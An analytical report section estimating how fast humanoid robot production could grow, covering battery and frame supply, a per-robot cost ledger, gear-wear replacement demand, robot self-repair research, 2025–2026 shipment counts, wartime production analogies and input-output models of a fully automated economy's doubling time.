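Making battery cells is among the more automated steps in building a humanoid. Machines coat metal foils with active material, dry and press them, wind or stack them, add a liquid electrolyte and seal the cell. People maintain the machines and work out why a batch has failed. Another production line joins the cells into a pack with cooling, cables and a circuit board that monitors them. Figure reports that 99.3% of its battery packs pass their tests the first time, compared with just over 80% of its finished robots.

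Battery supply is no obstacle. Suppose a 60 kg humanoid uses 400 watts on average and runs for three hours on a charge. It needs 1.2 kilowatt-hours, which takes 6 kg of cells at the 200 watt-hours per kilogram that Bezold and colleagues give for current cells. Denain and Rivière put world battery output at 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the packs for a million humanoids would take 0.06% of a year's output.

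The main problem with batteries is short running time. *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2025) gives four hours per charge for Apollo, a humanoid from the American company Apptronik, and two for Unitree's G1. It suggests building cells into the robot's frame to fit more energy into the same space, but this would probably make a worn battery harder to replace. Solid-state cells might store more than 500 watt-hours per kilogram, two and a half times as much as today's cells, but they are still expensive to make.

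A robot's frame is usually aluminium or steel. Die casting, in which a machine forces molten aluminium into a steel mould, is the obvious way to make frames in large numbers. The first industrial robot arm to work in a factory unloaded such a machine at General Motors in 1961. A press then trims the casting, and a machine tool cuts the bearing seats. People still change and repair moulds, smooth awkward edges and investigate hidden pores.

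Moulds are expensive, so companies making only a few hundred robots often cut parts from solid metal instead. Bezold and colleagues attribute much of the structure's cost to complicated aluminium parts such as knees and elbows, and expect these parts to become cheaper at larger production volumes. The metal is plentiful. A million humanoids with 16 kg of structure each would need 16,000 tonnes of aluminium, and smelters worldwide produce more than 70 million tonnes a year.

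### A ledger for one humanoid

The table describes an imaginary 60 kg humanoid, with the parts of its hands spread across the rows. The cost shares stay within McKinsey's ranges. Of the 50% for actuators, 10% is assumed to be electronics, and the rest is split between reducers and motors using Borunte's ratio for industrial arms. The mass shares use Nguyen and colleagues' 54% for actuators and the 6 kg battery. The other mass splits are guesses, and the automation ratings are judgements.

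| Part group | Cost | Mass | Automation today | Work people still do | Main outside dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gears, screws, bearings, joint housings | 25% | 30% | High for machining, mixed for fitting | Set up grinders, match parts | Precision grinders |
| Motors | 15% | 20% | High in large runs | Change tooling, wind short runs | Chinese magnets |
| Joint electronics, encoders | 10% | 4% | High | Load parts, repair boards | Mature-node chips |
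| Cameras, force and balance sensors | 12% | 2% | High for cameras, low for force sensors | Glue gauges, calibrate | A few specialist makers |
| Main computer | 11% | 2% | High | Maintain chip plants | Advanced chips |
| Frame and covers | 8% | 27% | High for casting, mixed for finishing | Change moulds, smooth edges | Aluminium, moulds |
| Battery | 7% | 10% | High for cells, mixed for packs | Maintain lines, connect packs | Cells, largely from China |
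| Wiring, cooling, seals | 12% | 5% | Low | Route cables, plug them in | Harness makers |

Roland Berger projects that assembling the parts, including labour, energy and overheads, will account for 15% of the value of humanoid sales in 2035. If the parts account for the other 85%, the ledger gives the following closure ratios, which are the shares of a robot that are made by robots.

| What robots do | Closure by mass | Closure by value |
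|---|---|---|
| Assembly only | 0% | 15% |
| Assembly and all mechanical parts | 57% | 43% |
| The same, plus motors with bought magnets | 75% | About 55% |

"Mechanical parts" means the first row of the ledger plus the frame and covers, together 33% of the parts cost. The value ratio for assembly and mechanical parts is 15% + 0.33 × 85% = 43%. This calculation generously assumes that robots do everything under the heading of assembly, that a part counts as robot-made if robots shaped it from bought metal, and that the factories and machine tools don't count. If bought metal made up a fifth of the mechanical parts' value and were counted as an outside purchase, the ratio would fall to 37%. The split between part groups matters less. If mechanical parts are half of the actuator cost, raising the actuator share from 40% to 60% raises the ratio from 39% to 47%.

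At 57% closure by mass, a tonne of outside parts would support only 2.3 tonnes of robots, far less than the NASA team hoped for on the Moon. But neither ratio measures how much human work remains. Motors count as outside parts in the 43% case, although Fanuc describes no human role in assembling its own. Wiring makes up little of the mass but takes a lot of manual work. Force sensors are similar, since McKinsey reports that their makers use little automation.

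### One task in twenty

Robots may not need to take over every task for their numbers to grow many times over. Binder (2026), a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that if people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers, because the people freed from the other 19 tasks can all move to the last one. Binder expects that by then someone will probably have automated the last tasks too.

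The arithmetic is right if "one task in 20" means one hour of work in 20 and anyone can do the remaining job. More generally, let *s* be the share of working hours that only people can supply, and *q* the share of the workforce able to do that work. Output can grow by a factor of

*q* / *s*

before labour runs short. With *s* = 5% and *q* = 100%, that factor is 20. But suppose the last task is setting up gear grinders, and only the 5% of workers who already do it know how. Then the factor is 1, so output can't grow at all until somebody trains more of them. If every expert could train two newcomers in three years, the number of experts would triple every three years and take about eight years to grow twentyfold. If there are several such tasks, the one with the scarcest skill sets the limit.

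Binder's argument is much stronger for work that people can learn in a few weeks, such as plugging in cables or helping a stuck robot. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a paper on space settlements, gives the example of 100 robots that each need a remote operator for half an hour a day, which adds up to 50 hours of human work. If the robots run around the clock, that is one human hour for every 48 robot hours. Cutting the help each robot needs to five minutes a day reduces the total to 8.3 hours, or one human hour for every 288 robot hours.

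Some jobs, such as testing how long a new gear lasts, can't be sped up by adding people. Roland Berger says most companies that supply parts to humanoid makers' main suppliers are still testing and need at least one to two years to reach mass production. These waits slow growth but don't cap it, because a manufacturer can run many tests at once and then copy an approved production line. However, each redesign may bring another wait.

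A missing part can be a harder limit. A robot factory can build only as many robots as its scarcest part allows. If gear production grows fourfold while everything else grows twentyfold, robot production grows fourfold. Workers freed from other jobs can't make up the difference unless they have grinding machines to use. Binder bases his growth estimates on US data for 402 industries, which is detailed for an economic model but too coarse to show a shortage of one size of gear. Over a few weeks, a shortage of even a very cheap chip can halt a production line, as the Nexperia dispute showed. Engineers could design around a shortage given several years, so it should delay growth more often than stop it.

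Even if Binder is right about growth, an economy twenty times larger that still needed people for 5% of its work would fail Cotra's test. It would stop if those people disappeared, unless robots could learn their jobs before stocks ran out.

### Keeping a million robots running

A robot workforce also has to replace its own worn parts before it can grow. If *N* robots contain *g* gears each, run for *h* hours a year and wear out a gear after *L* hours on average, they need

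*R* = *N* × *g* × *h* / *L*

replacement gears a year. Take a million humanoids with 12 strain wave gears each, running nonstop for 8,760 hours a year, and assume that a gear lasts 10,000 hours. They would need about 10.5 million gears a year, close to Denain and Rivière's estimate of 12 million for current world output.

| How the robots work | Assumed gear life | Replacement gears per year |
|---|---|---|
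| Nonstop | 10,000 hours | 10.5 million |
| Nonstop, with 21% less torque | 20,000 hours | 5.3 million |
| Nonstop, with half the torque | 80,000 hours | 1.3 million |
| 16 hours a day | 10,000 hours | 7.0 million |
| 16 hours a day, with 21% less torque | 20,000 hours | 3.5 million |
| 2,000 hours a year, like a person | 10,000 hours | 2.4 million |

The rows with less torque use Harmonic Drive's rule that a gear's life falls with the cube of its load. An average life of 10,000 hours is pessimistic for steady work. At the company's 50,000-hour rating for its stronger gears, a million humanoids running nonstop would need 2.1 million replacement gears a year. But the rating doesn't cover falls and hard footsteps. In tests of two-legged humanoids at Bezold and colleagues' institutes, the joints wore heavily and lost precision, so robots doing fine work may need new gears long before the old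 ones break.

New robots can only be built with the gears left over after repairs. If repairs needed none, 12 million gears a year would be enough for a million new humanoids. Once a million robots were running nonstop on gears that last 10,000 hours, only 1.5 million gears a year would be left, enough for about 124,000 new robots. At 1.14 million robots, replacements would use up the entire supply. If world output is only 2.41 million gears a year, the lower estimate, that would happen at about 229,000 robots. The problem can go unnoticed while a fleet is young, because most of its gears haven't worn out yet.

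Stockpiling spare gears postpones the shortage but doesn't change the average demand. A store of 12 million gears would keep the million nonstop robots going for almost 14 months, or five years if they worked 2,000 hours a year. Robots that share a store need fewer spares each. If gears fail at random and deliveries take four weeks, a single nonstop robot needs three spares on hand to be about 99% sure of not running out. A site with 100 robots needs only about one per robot for similar protection, provided that all the gears are the same size.

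Other parts may wear out sooner. According to Roland Berger, advanced robot hands currently last less than a year in volume use, so a million two-handed robots would need more than two million new hands a year. Assuming a battery survives 2,000 full charges, it would last 6,000 hours at three hours per charge. A million humanoids running nonstop would then use up about 1.5 million packs a year. That is less than 0.1% of world battery output, so hands and gears are the bigger concern.

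### Robots that repair robots

At 10.5 gear replacements per robot per year, and assuming each takes two hours, repairs would take only 21 of the year's 8,760 hours. The harder problem is finding the fault and taking the joint apart without damaging it.

Swapping small units also saves parts. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* has an example with *n* = 100 machines of *m* = 0.5 tonnes each, with a failure rate *λ* of 8% a year. Replacing every failed machine whole would take 4 tonnes of imports a year. If robots can fix a share *c* = 80% of the failures by swapping a module of *m*ₓ = 0.1 tonnes, the total falls to

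*nλ*[(1 − *c*)*m* + *cm*ₓ] = 1.44 tonnes,

before counting spare parts for the repair robots. The same idea applies inside a joint. Since the bearing usually limits the life of a strain wave gear, replacing only the bearing could save the expensive toothed parts if they were still accurate enough.

Some designers are already making repairs easier. The open-source humanoid Asimov 1 has cheap standard parts that fail first under overload to protect the larger assemblies. Its maker, Menlo, says these parts can be swapped in minutes. Owners of *Arcadian* can reprint its broken plastic parts. Figure has software that traces a fault to its cause within minutes and has set up a field service system for its robots, but the company doesn't claim that robots do the repairs.

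The most direct evidence comes from the University of Tokyo. *Unit-Assembly Module Design Enabling Easy Disassembly and Automatic Assembly for Recyclable Robots* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint made of nine units that magnets and interlocking shapes hold together, without screws or glue. The units align themselves even if a robot misplaces them by 1–2 mm, and a robot arm put together four of the nine. A practised person could take the whole joint apart in 90 seconds, and it still worked after 120 rounds of disassembly and reassembly, with slightly worse control. However, the team tested the plastic joint at no more than 0.1 newton-metres, while a humanoid's knee may need a thousand times as much. A joint that strong would need metal parts and firmer locks, which would be harder for a robot to undo.

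Old or damaged machines are less predictable than a joint designed for repair. Researchers at Germany's Karlsruhe Institute of Technology built a robot system that changes its plan when a part is stuck or missing, and tested it on three products, according to eWeek's *KIT Robot Adapts Mid-Task to Disassemble Broken Machines*. *A Modular Dual-Arm Robotic Cell for Disassembly and Repair* (2026) describes two arms that work on industrial control electronics. One arm steadies an old plastic housing or a large circuit board while the other removes screws, so the system avoids clamps that might crack the part. If such a system became reliable, it could help repair old control boards that are too few to justify a production line.

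Robots have also done simple maintenance on themselves. IEEE Spectrum's *Japanese Researchers Teaching Robots to Repair Themselves* reports that in 2019 another University of Tokyo team taught a robot to tighten its own screws. The robot needed a digital model showing where every screw was, and it couldn't directly detect a loose one. UBTech's Walker S2 detects when its battery needs changing, according to The Rundown AI's *Robot swaps its own battery, works 24/7*. A team at Harbin Institute of Technology instead used modular robots that rearrange themselves around a failed joint, which keeps the robot useful without a spare part but leaves the joint broken.

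None of these robots has found a worn gear in a working humanoid, replaced it and recalibrated the joint without help. On the International Space Station, the robot Dextre already replaces batteries that weigh about 100 kg, but people on the ground operate it. A robot workforce would also need to fix its own repair robots. If every robot in a fleet used the same gear, one bad batch could disable the repair robots along with the rest. A few fixed arms with a different type of gear, from another supplier, would be a cheap safeguard.

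## How fast can robot production grow with human workers?

People can staff new robot factories long before robots can do all the work in them. Denain and Rivière estimate how fast production could grow in that period, assuming that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run everything and mostly ignoring any help from robots. They think the world could be building 1.5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 if demand surges at the end of 2027.

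### Growth up to 2025

The table gives their estimates of production in 2025 and of how long yearly output takes to double, based on the trend since 2022.

| Robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 300% |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months | 130% |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 29% |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months | 22% |
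| Arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 9% |

If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, makers would build about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend because it starts from a few hundred robots, and output can grow from there to a few thousand without large factories or new suppliers. Most buyers have also wanted humanoids for research or publicity, so past sales are a poor guide to demand for robots that do useful work. The quadruped trend is more reliable because customers use these machines for inspection and security. Chinese makers have also brought prices down to more than 90% below those of the American company Boston Dynamics, with the simplest models at about $1,600.

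The market for robot arms is much older. According to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) release *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024, which brought the number in use to 5 million. Annual installations in China rose by almost 60,000, which was about the entire global increase, so installations elsewhere hardly grew. IFR forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, or about 7% growth a year after 2026.

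### How many humanoids did makers ship in 2026?

Counts of humanoids differ widely, partly because the organizations counting them define "humanoid" differently. For 2025, Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives a total of 16,000, which matches Denain and Rivière's estimate. Omdia counted about 13,000, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). The IFR counted only 7,000, but it included only robots taller than 140 cm for commercial and professional use, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Unitree's G1, which has shipped more units than any other model, is too short to qualify at 132 cm. Unitree objects to counting robots on wheels, which make up part of AgiBot's sales, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron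 los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026).

Estimates for the first half of 2026 range even more widely:

- Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026).
- Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 22,000.
- The research firm IDC counted about 25,000, according to Webtekno's *İnsansı Robot Sevkiyatında %432'lik Rekor Artış*.
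- A Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone, as ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports.
- The head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China, according to 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*.

The three research firms agree more closely on growth. Their figures imply that shipments grew by a factor of 3.7 to 5.3 in a year, doubling every five to six months. Growth then seems to have slowed a little. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports more than 16,000 shipments in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the first nine months. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the total for 2026 will be about 54,000, or 3.4 times the 2025 figure, which would mean doubling about every seven months.

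But the doubts about demand still apply. More than 60% of the humanoids that Counterpoint Research counted in the first half of 2026 went to shows, research and collecting training data. Manufacturing took 13% and warehouses 5%, together about 4,000 robots. Smart Analytics Global puts "industrial and commercial" uses at over 70%, but that category may include shops and rented performers. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from theme parks, shops and other public places, while factory and warehouse projects were still trials.

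### What war did to production

To estimate how much faster output could grow if humanoids became able to do most manual work, Denain and Rivière looked at six products for which war suddenly raised demand. For each one, they compared yearly growth before and after the shock. A figure of 2 means production doubled each year. The last two columns are calculated from their figures. The final column shows what yearly humanoid production would be after three years of growth at the post-shock rate, starting from 200,000 a year.

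| Product | Growth before | Growth after | After ÷ before | Humanoids a year after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 4.4 million |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 18 million |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 1.4 million |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 20 million |
| Drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 0.5 million |
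| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 million |

Denain and Rivière conclude from the cases they consider most comparable that a shock multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. This range fits the planes, tanks and shells but leaves out rubber, which grew from almost nothing, and drones. The drones' yearly growth factor of 1.32 doesn't fit well with the growth of small piloted drone makers, which according to the report went from artisan workshops to over 2 million drones a year, so the drone row may cover a wider category.

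If output grows by a factor *g* each year and the shock multiplies that by *a*, the new doubling time in months is

12 × ln 2 / ln(*ag*).

For quadrupeds, *g* is 2.3. An *a* of 1.4 shortens their doubling time from 10 months to about 7, and an *a* of 2.2 to about 5. The same method gives doubling times of 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots.

For humanoids, the scenario starts at the end of 2027 with output of about 200,000 a year. It assumes growth will have slowed by then to a doubling every nine months, or *g* = 2.5. The shock raises *g* to between 3.5 and 5.5. Three years later, output would be between 200,000 × 3.5³ ≈ 9 million and 200,000 × 5.5³ ≈ 33 million a year, which the report gives as roughly 10 to 30 million.

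The upper end is hard to defend, because output didn't grow 5.5-fold a year in any of the six cases. Fighter production sped up by a factor of 2.2 from a slow start, and an industry that already more than doubles every year may have much less room to speed up. Applying the wartime growth rates directly, as in the table's last column, gives 0.5 to 20 million humanoids a year. So the comparison shows growth to several million is possible, but doesn't narrow the range much further.

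It is also unclear whether wartime production growth overstates or understates how fast robot production could grow. Wartime governments could order car plants to build tanks, but nobody could easily order the makers of gear grinders and bearings to serve robot companies first. However, a robot that could replace most manual labour would have a far larger market than any of these products, so investors would have a strong reason to pay for every missing machine.

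### Factories and the people to fill them

A sudden rise in demand can't raise output much until new factories open. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China could be ready in six to nine months at best, although 10 to 12 is more usual. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more.

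Converting an existing car plant is faster. Ford took eight to ten months to switch a large plant in Louisville, Kentucky, to electric vehicles. More recently, Tesla switched a line in Fremont, California, from cars to Optimus humanoids. Car production on that line ended in spring 2026, and Tesla cleared the line in 46 days, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. In October the company announced that it had started building robots there. The change took roughly half a year, although starting a line is much easier than running it at full speed.

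The floor space estimate is based on RoboFab, Agility's factory for Digit, which has 70,000 square feet (6,500 m²) and a target of 10,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière assume that it could make 60% of that, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, which is close to the output of car factories. Ten million humanoids a year would then need 110 million square feet (about 10 square kilometres), or some 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas. Building them all at once would take 40,000 construction workers, at 2,000 per factory.

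Denain and Rivière estimate that another 40,000 to 120,000 people would run the factories, based on staffing at battery and car plants. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is only 8 to 24 hours of labour per robot. RoboFab's own plan calls for 500 staff, and the same density across 110 million square feet would mean about 790,000 people, or 160 hours per robot. Larger plants should need fewer people per robot, as their report says, but a sixfold reduction is a lot to assume for a product with so many cables and joints. Denain and Rivière's estimate also excludes the people who make the parts. Even so, 790,000 is less than four times the workforce of the harness maker Yazaki, so finding enough assembly workers should be possible, and they could train while the factories were being built.

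### Announced capacity and actual output

Factories often make far less than their owners say they could. RoboFab builds an estimated 150 to 500 robots a year, at most 5% of its target. The table compares plans and output at five other companies. The 2026 figures for UBTech and AgiBot add up Counterpoint's counts for the first three quarters.

| Company | Stated capacity or target | Output |
|---|---|---|
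| Tesla | 1 million a year at Fremont, later 10 million in Texas | No figure published |
| Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics | 30,000 robots a year by 2028 | Not yet shipping humanoids in volume |
| Figure | Up to 12,000 a year on its first line | Over 350 delivered by its factory by April 2026 |
| UBTech | One robot every ten minutes at Liuzhou, or 52,000 a year if it never stopped | About 4,100 in nine months |
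| AgiBot | Revenue of over 10 billion yuan by 2027, or roughly 50,000 robots at average prices | About 14,300 in nine months |

Unitree shipped about 11,200 humanoids in the same nine months. 1X, which makes home humanoids, was not yet shipping in volume in the first half of the year, according to Webtekno. Figure's factory had produced hundreds of robots, but IDC counted only dozens of shipments in that half-year, probably because Figure kept most of them for its own work.

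The Chinese makers are much closer to large-scale production. In April, IDC (2026) expected several leading companies to be able to make tens of thousands of robots a year by the end of 2026. But AgiBot's shipments were roughly flat, at about 4,600 in the third quarter compared with an average of 4,850 in the first two. UBTech's jumped from about 500 a quarter to 3,200, helped by a new line of lifelike robots for reception desks and exhibitions. UBTech also raised its 2026 target for the Walker S, its factory humanoid, from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000, but the shipment figures don't show how many Walker S robots it has delivered.

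Tesla has the most ambitious plans. Elon Musk wants to build 20,000 Optimus robots a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). That is about a million a year, five times what Denain and Rivière project for the whole world at that date. Tesla shipped between 150 and 500 humanoids in 2025, according to Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025*. To reach Musk's target from there, its output would have to double about every three months.

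Musk expects growth to start slowly. Tesla is still working on the hands, reliability and service life, and he expects to finish this work around the end of 2027, when production is supposed to reach full speed. In December 2026 he told shareholders to expect a useful robot made at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage*. A company that builds a million robots a year before settling the design must be willing to repair or scrap many of them. Tesla could still use early models, since it wants 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks and produce training data.

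### The end of 2030

Denain and Rivière arrive at lower numbers than the wartime comparison gives because they account for limits on factories and parts. If demand surges at the end of 2027, companies will spend much of 2028 building plants, which leaves about two years of fast production.

| Humanoids a year at the end of 2030 | Denain and Rivière's judgement | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
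| 1.5–3 million | Clearly achievable | Roughly the growth in reducer output that makers already plan |
| 5–10 million | Plausible | Much faster growth in reducers, and several rounds of factories finished on time |
| Over 15 million | Only if things go unusually well | About 30 times today's reducer output, and probably simple hands |

Forecasters who don't assume a sudden surge expect less. For 2030, Smart Analytics Global forecasts half a million humanoids and IDC 750,000, up from 510,000 in its April forecast. Bank of America expects 1.2 million, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, but the bank's forecast of 90,000 for 2026 now looks much too high. IDC's forecast would require output to double about once a year from the likely 2026 total, which would be a sharp slowdown from the recent trend.

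The lowest of the three ranges looks reasonable as long as the surge happens. Even without a surge, doubling every nine months from the end of 2027 would bring output to 3.2 million a year by the end of 2030. The main uncertainty is whether robots will be good enough by 2027 for anyone to want millions of them. Factory humanoids were still slower than people in 2026, and Musk doesn't expect to deliver Optimus to customers until late 2027. If capable robots arrive two years later, the whole schedule slips by two years, although gear makers would have that extra time to expand.

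Even 10 million humanoids a year would be few compared with the human workforce. At that rate, building a billion would take a century, not counting replacements for those that wear out.

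## How fast could robot production grow without human workers?

A fleet of ten million robots that doubled every year would reach a billion in less than seven years. Growth that fast would require new robots to help build the next ones, along with everything else in the production loop. Forethought and Damon Binder each estimate that such a system could double roughly every one to two years with current production methods. Both assume that robots and AI can already do all the work.

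### Why six weeks is too short

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts, starts with a robot that costs $30,000 and works almost around the clock. If it replaces people who cost $30 an hour, its work is worth about $260,000 a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. An owner who spent all the earnings on more robots as they came in could double the fleet every four weeks.

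A single owner might manage this for a while, because the robot factory already exists and has other customers. But if every owner tried it, the factory would soon reach capacity, and so would the plants that supply its gears, steel and electricity. The number of robots could then double only as fast as the capacity of all those plants, and a plant costs far more than a robot and takes much longer to build.

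Forethought makes a rough correction for this. It assumes that a robot costs $100,000 and earns $240,000 a year, six times the pay of an American manual worker, because it works day and night and twice as productively as average. The payback time is five months. But part of the robot's price pays for the factory, whose owner typically recovers the cost over about ten years. If robots have to double in *D* years, so do factories, and buyers have to pay for them in *D* years instead of ten. Let *f* be the share of the robot's price that pays for factories. The robot earns enough to cover its full cost when

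240,000 × *D* = 100,000 × (1 − *f* + 10*f*/*D*).

*D* is 1.1 years if factories account for a fifth of the price and 2.0 years if they account for all of it. Forethought also gives a range of one to two years, then shortens it to about a year or less because AI would replace the paid engineers and managers who now add to the cost of a robot.

Forethought puts more weight on a second estimate, which compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022 US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that value were new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in 5.4 / 2.6 = 2.1 years. (The published note gives both totals in billions and inverts the doubling-time fractions, but its answers match the corrected versions.) Forethought thinks AI management could cut this time by a factor of two to four, which again gives about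 a year or less.

That factor is the weakest part of the estimate, because it comes from the gaps between average and excellent workers and firms today. The 2.1-year figure is also crude. It leaves out wear, mines and power stations, which would lengthen it, and the output of equipment added during those two years, which would shorten it. Forethought's own estimates differ, from about a year in its summary to "a few years" at the end of its appendix. For comparison, the world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two.

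### Everything has to double together

Binder replaces these rough corrections with an input-output table, a national account of what each industry buys from every other. He uses the US tables, which cover about 400 industries, to calculate the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy could grow if it reinvested all its output.

Let *x* be a list of every industry's yearly output in dollars. Three tables show what each dollar of output requires: *A* lists the goods that production uses up, *D* the equipment that wears out each year, and *K* the buildings and equipment that must be in place. If people consume nothing and every industry grows at the same rate *g*, the balance is

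*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*.

The last term is the new equipment. An industry that grows by half in a year must add half as much equipment as it already has.

An invented economy with two industries shows how this works. One makes machines, the other makes metal, and both need machines to operate.

| Per year | Machine industry | Metal industry |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $100 | $50 |
| Metal used up | $40 | $10 |
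| Machines in place | $80 | $80 |
| Machines worn out | $8 | $8 |

The two industries use up all $50 of metal. Of the $100 of new machines, $16 replace worn-out ones, which leaves $84 to add to a stock of $160. The growth rate is therefore 84 / 160 = 0.525 a year. The doubling time is

*T* = ln 2 / *g*,

or 1.3 years. If the metal industry started out twice as large, the economy wouldn't grow any faster, because the extra metal would have no use until the machine industry caught up.

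With 400 industries, nobody can find the right proportions by inspection. Rearranging the balance gives

(*I* − *A* − *D*)⁻¹*Kx* = (1/*g*)*x*,

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. The equation asks for a list of outputs that the matrix on the left only scales up or down without changing its proportions. Mathematicians call such a list an eigenvector and the scaling factor its eigenvalue. In an economy where every industry depends on the others, only one eigenvector has positive output everywhere, and its eigenvalue is 1/*g*. In the example, the eigenvalue is 160 / 84, or 1.9.

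### Fourteen months to double

Binder replaces each industry's human labour with robots and computing. He assumes that a server, including its share of the data centre, costs $425,000 and replaces over a hundred workers. The table shows his results for "emergency" utilisation, in which every plant runs day and night and stops only for maintenance, cooling and tool changes. Each row adds one more cost to those above it.

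| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining at twice today's cost in equipment | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Robots themselves hardly slow the growth. In the fastest-growing version of the economy, they make up 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%, while construction and machinery together make up 37%. Most of what has to double is buildings and machines, so the six-week payback is a poor guide to the doubling time.

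If robots and computing were both ten times as expensive, the growth rate at emergency utilisation would fall by about two-fifths, from 0.79 to 0.46. That is a significant drop, although Binder says in his August 2026 article that a tenfold increase wouldn't affect growth significantly. If plants also kept to their current hours at those higher costs, the rate would be 0.33, and the economy would take just over two years to double. The range of possible costs is also wide, because the estimate Binder uses for the human brain's computing power is uncertain by four orders of magnitude.

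Binder's allowance for mining and energy looks too small. He doubles mining costs to cover both poorer ores and a move away from fossil fuels. Metals are not much of a problem, since he expects copper mining to need two to three times as much equipment over the first several doublings, which barely affects overall growth. Oil is a bigger problem, because building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would nearly exhaust the reserves. In his model, the growth rate is only 0.45 after a complete switch to solar panels with four hours of battery storage, and 0.50 with nuclear power. Those figures don't include construction delays, so a robot economy that gave up fossil fuels would probably take more than a year and a half to double even if it reinvested everything.

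### Waiting for buildings

A factory under construction ties up steel and machines that produce nothing until it opens. At today's growth rates the loss from waiting is small, but an economy that doubles every ten months could more than quadruple in the two years that some factories take to build.

Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a simple economy with one industry to show the effect. If each dollar of equipment produces *r* dollars of new equipment a year, and new equipment takes *L* years to come into use, the growth rate *g* satisfies

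*g* = *re*^(−*gL*).

With *r* = 0.79 and no delay, growth is 0.79 a year. A half-year delay reduces it to 0.59, and a one-year delay to 0.49. Delays also weaken the benefit of better machines. With a one-year delay, doubling *r* raises growth by only about half, from 0.49 to 0.75.

The relevant delay is roughly half the construction time, because builders install some materials only shortly before a factory opens. Binder's figure of 0.59 assumes an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. He thinks robot crews working day and night could build ordinary plants in three to six months. His assumption is therefore fairly cautious for a car factory but optimistic for a chip plant.

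### The first doubling takes longest

An economy can grow at its von Neumann rate only once its industries are in the right proportions, and US industries are far from those proportions today. Machinery would have to rise from 1.1% of US output to 17%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. The United States has plenty of shops and offices but too few machine tools to start doubling everything at once.

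Binder models the change with a simpler table of 71 industries. In the model, investors compete for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods rise at first. Electricity is among the slowest industries to expand, because it is already large and needs a lot of equipment for each dollar of output. It takes about four years to double and about two more to double again. Robot production grows from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

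At a steady doubling every 14 months, energy output would be more than 30 times as large after six years, but only four times as large in the transition model. The model starts from full automation, so the four years don't include the time that robots need to learn the work. Human workers could shorten the wait by building gear factories and power stations before robots are ready, as in the surge that Denain and Rivière describe.

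### Could better methods speed it up?

Current production methods suit an economy where labour is expensive and interest rates are low. Part 3 changes them without assuming any new inventions:

- Workplaces without people don't need offices, canteens or payroll departments. Binder is most confident about this saving, which by itself gives a growth rate of 0.88 after delays.
- AI could run the average plant more like the best ones. In a typical industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more from the same inputs, and Binder assumes that AI closes a third of the gap.
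- Machines could be cheaper and wear out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years spends most of its life as a negligible part of the total.
- Factories could use more robots and less specialised equipment, since robot labour would cost about 8% of a human wage.

Together, these changes raise the growth rate to about 1.3 or 1.4. Binder also looks at American tables going back to 1947. The von Neumann growth rate has more than halved since then, because companies kept replacing workers with machines. A 1947 steel mill used more workers but less equipment per tonne of steel, and with cheap robot labour, its methods could again be the better choice. Binder picks the cheapest method from any era for the goods that can be compared, and gets a central range of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

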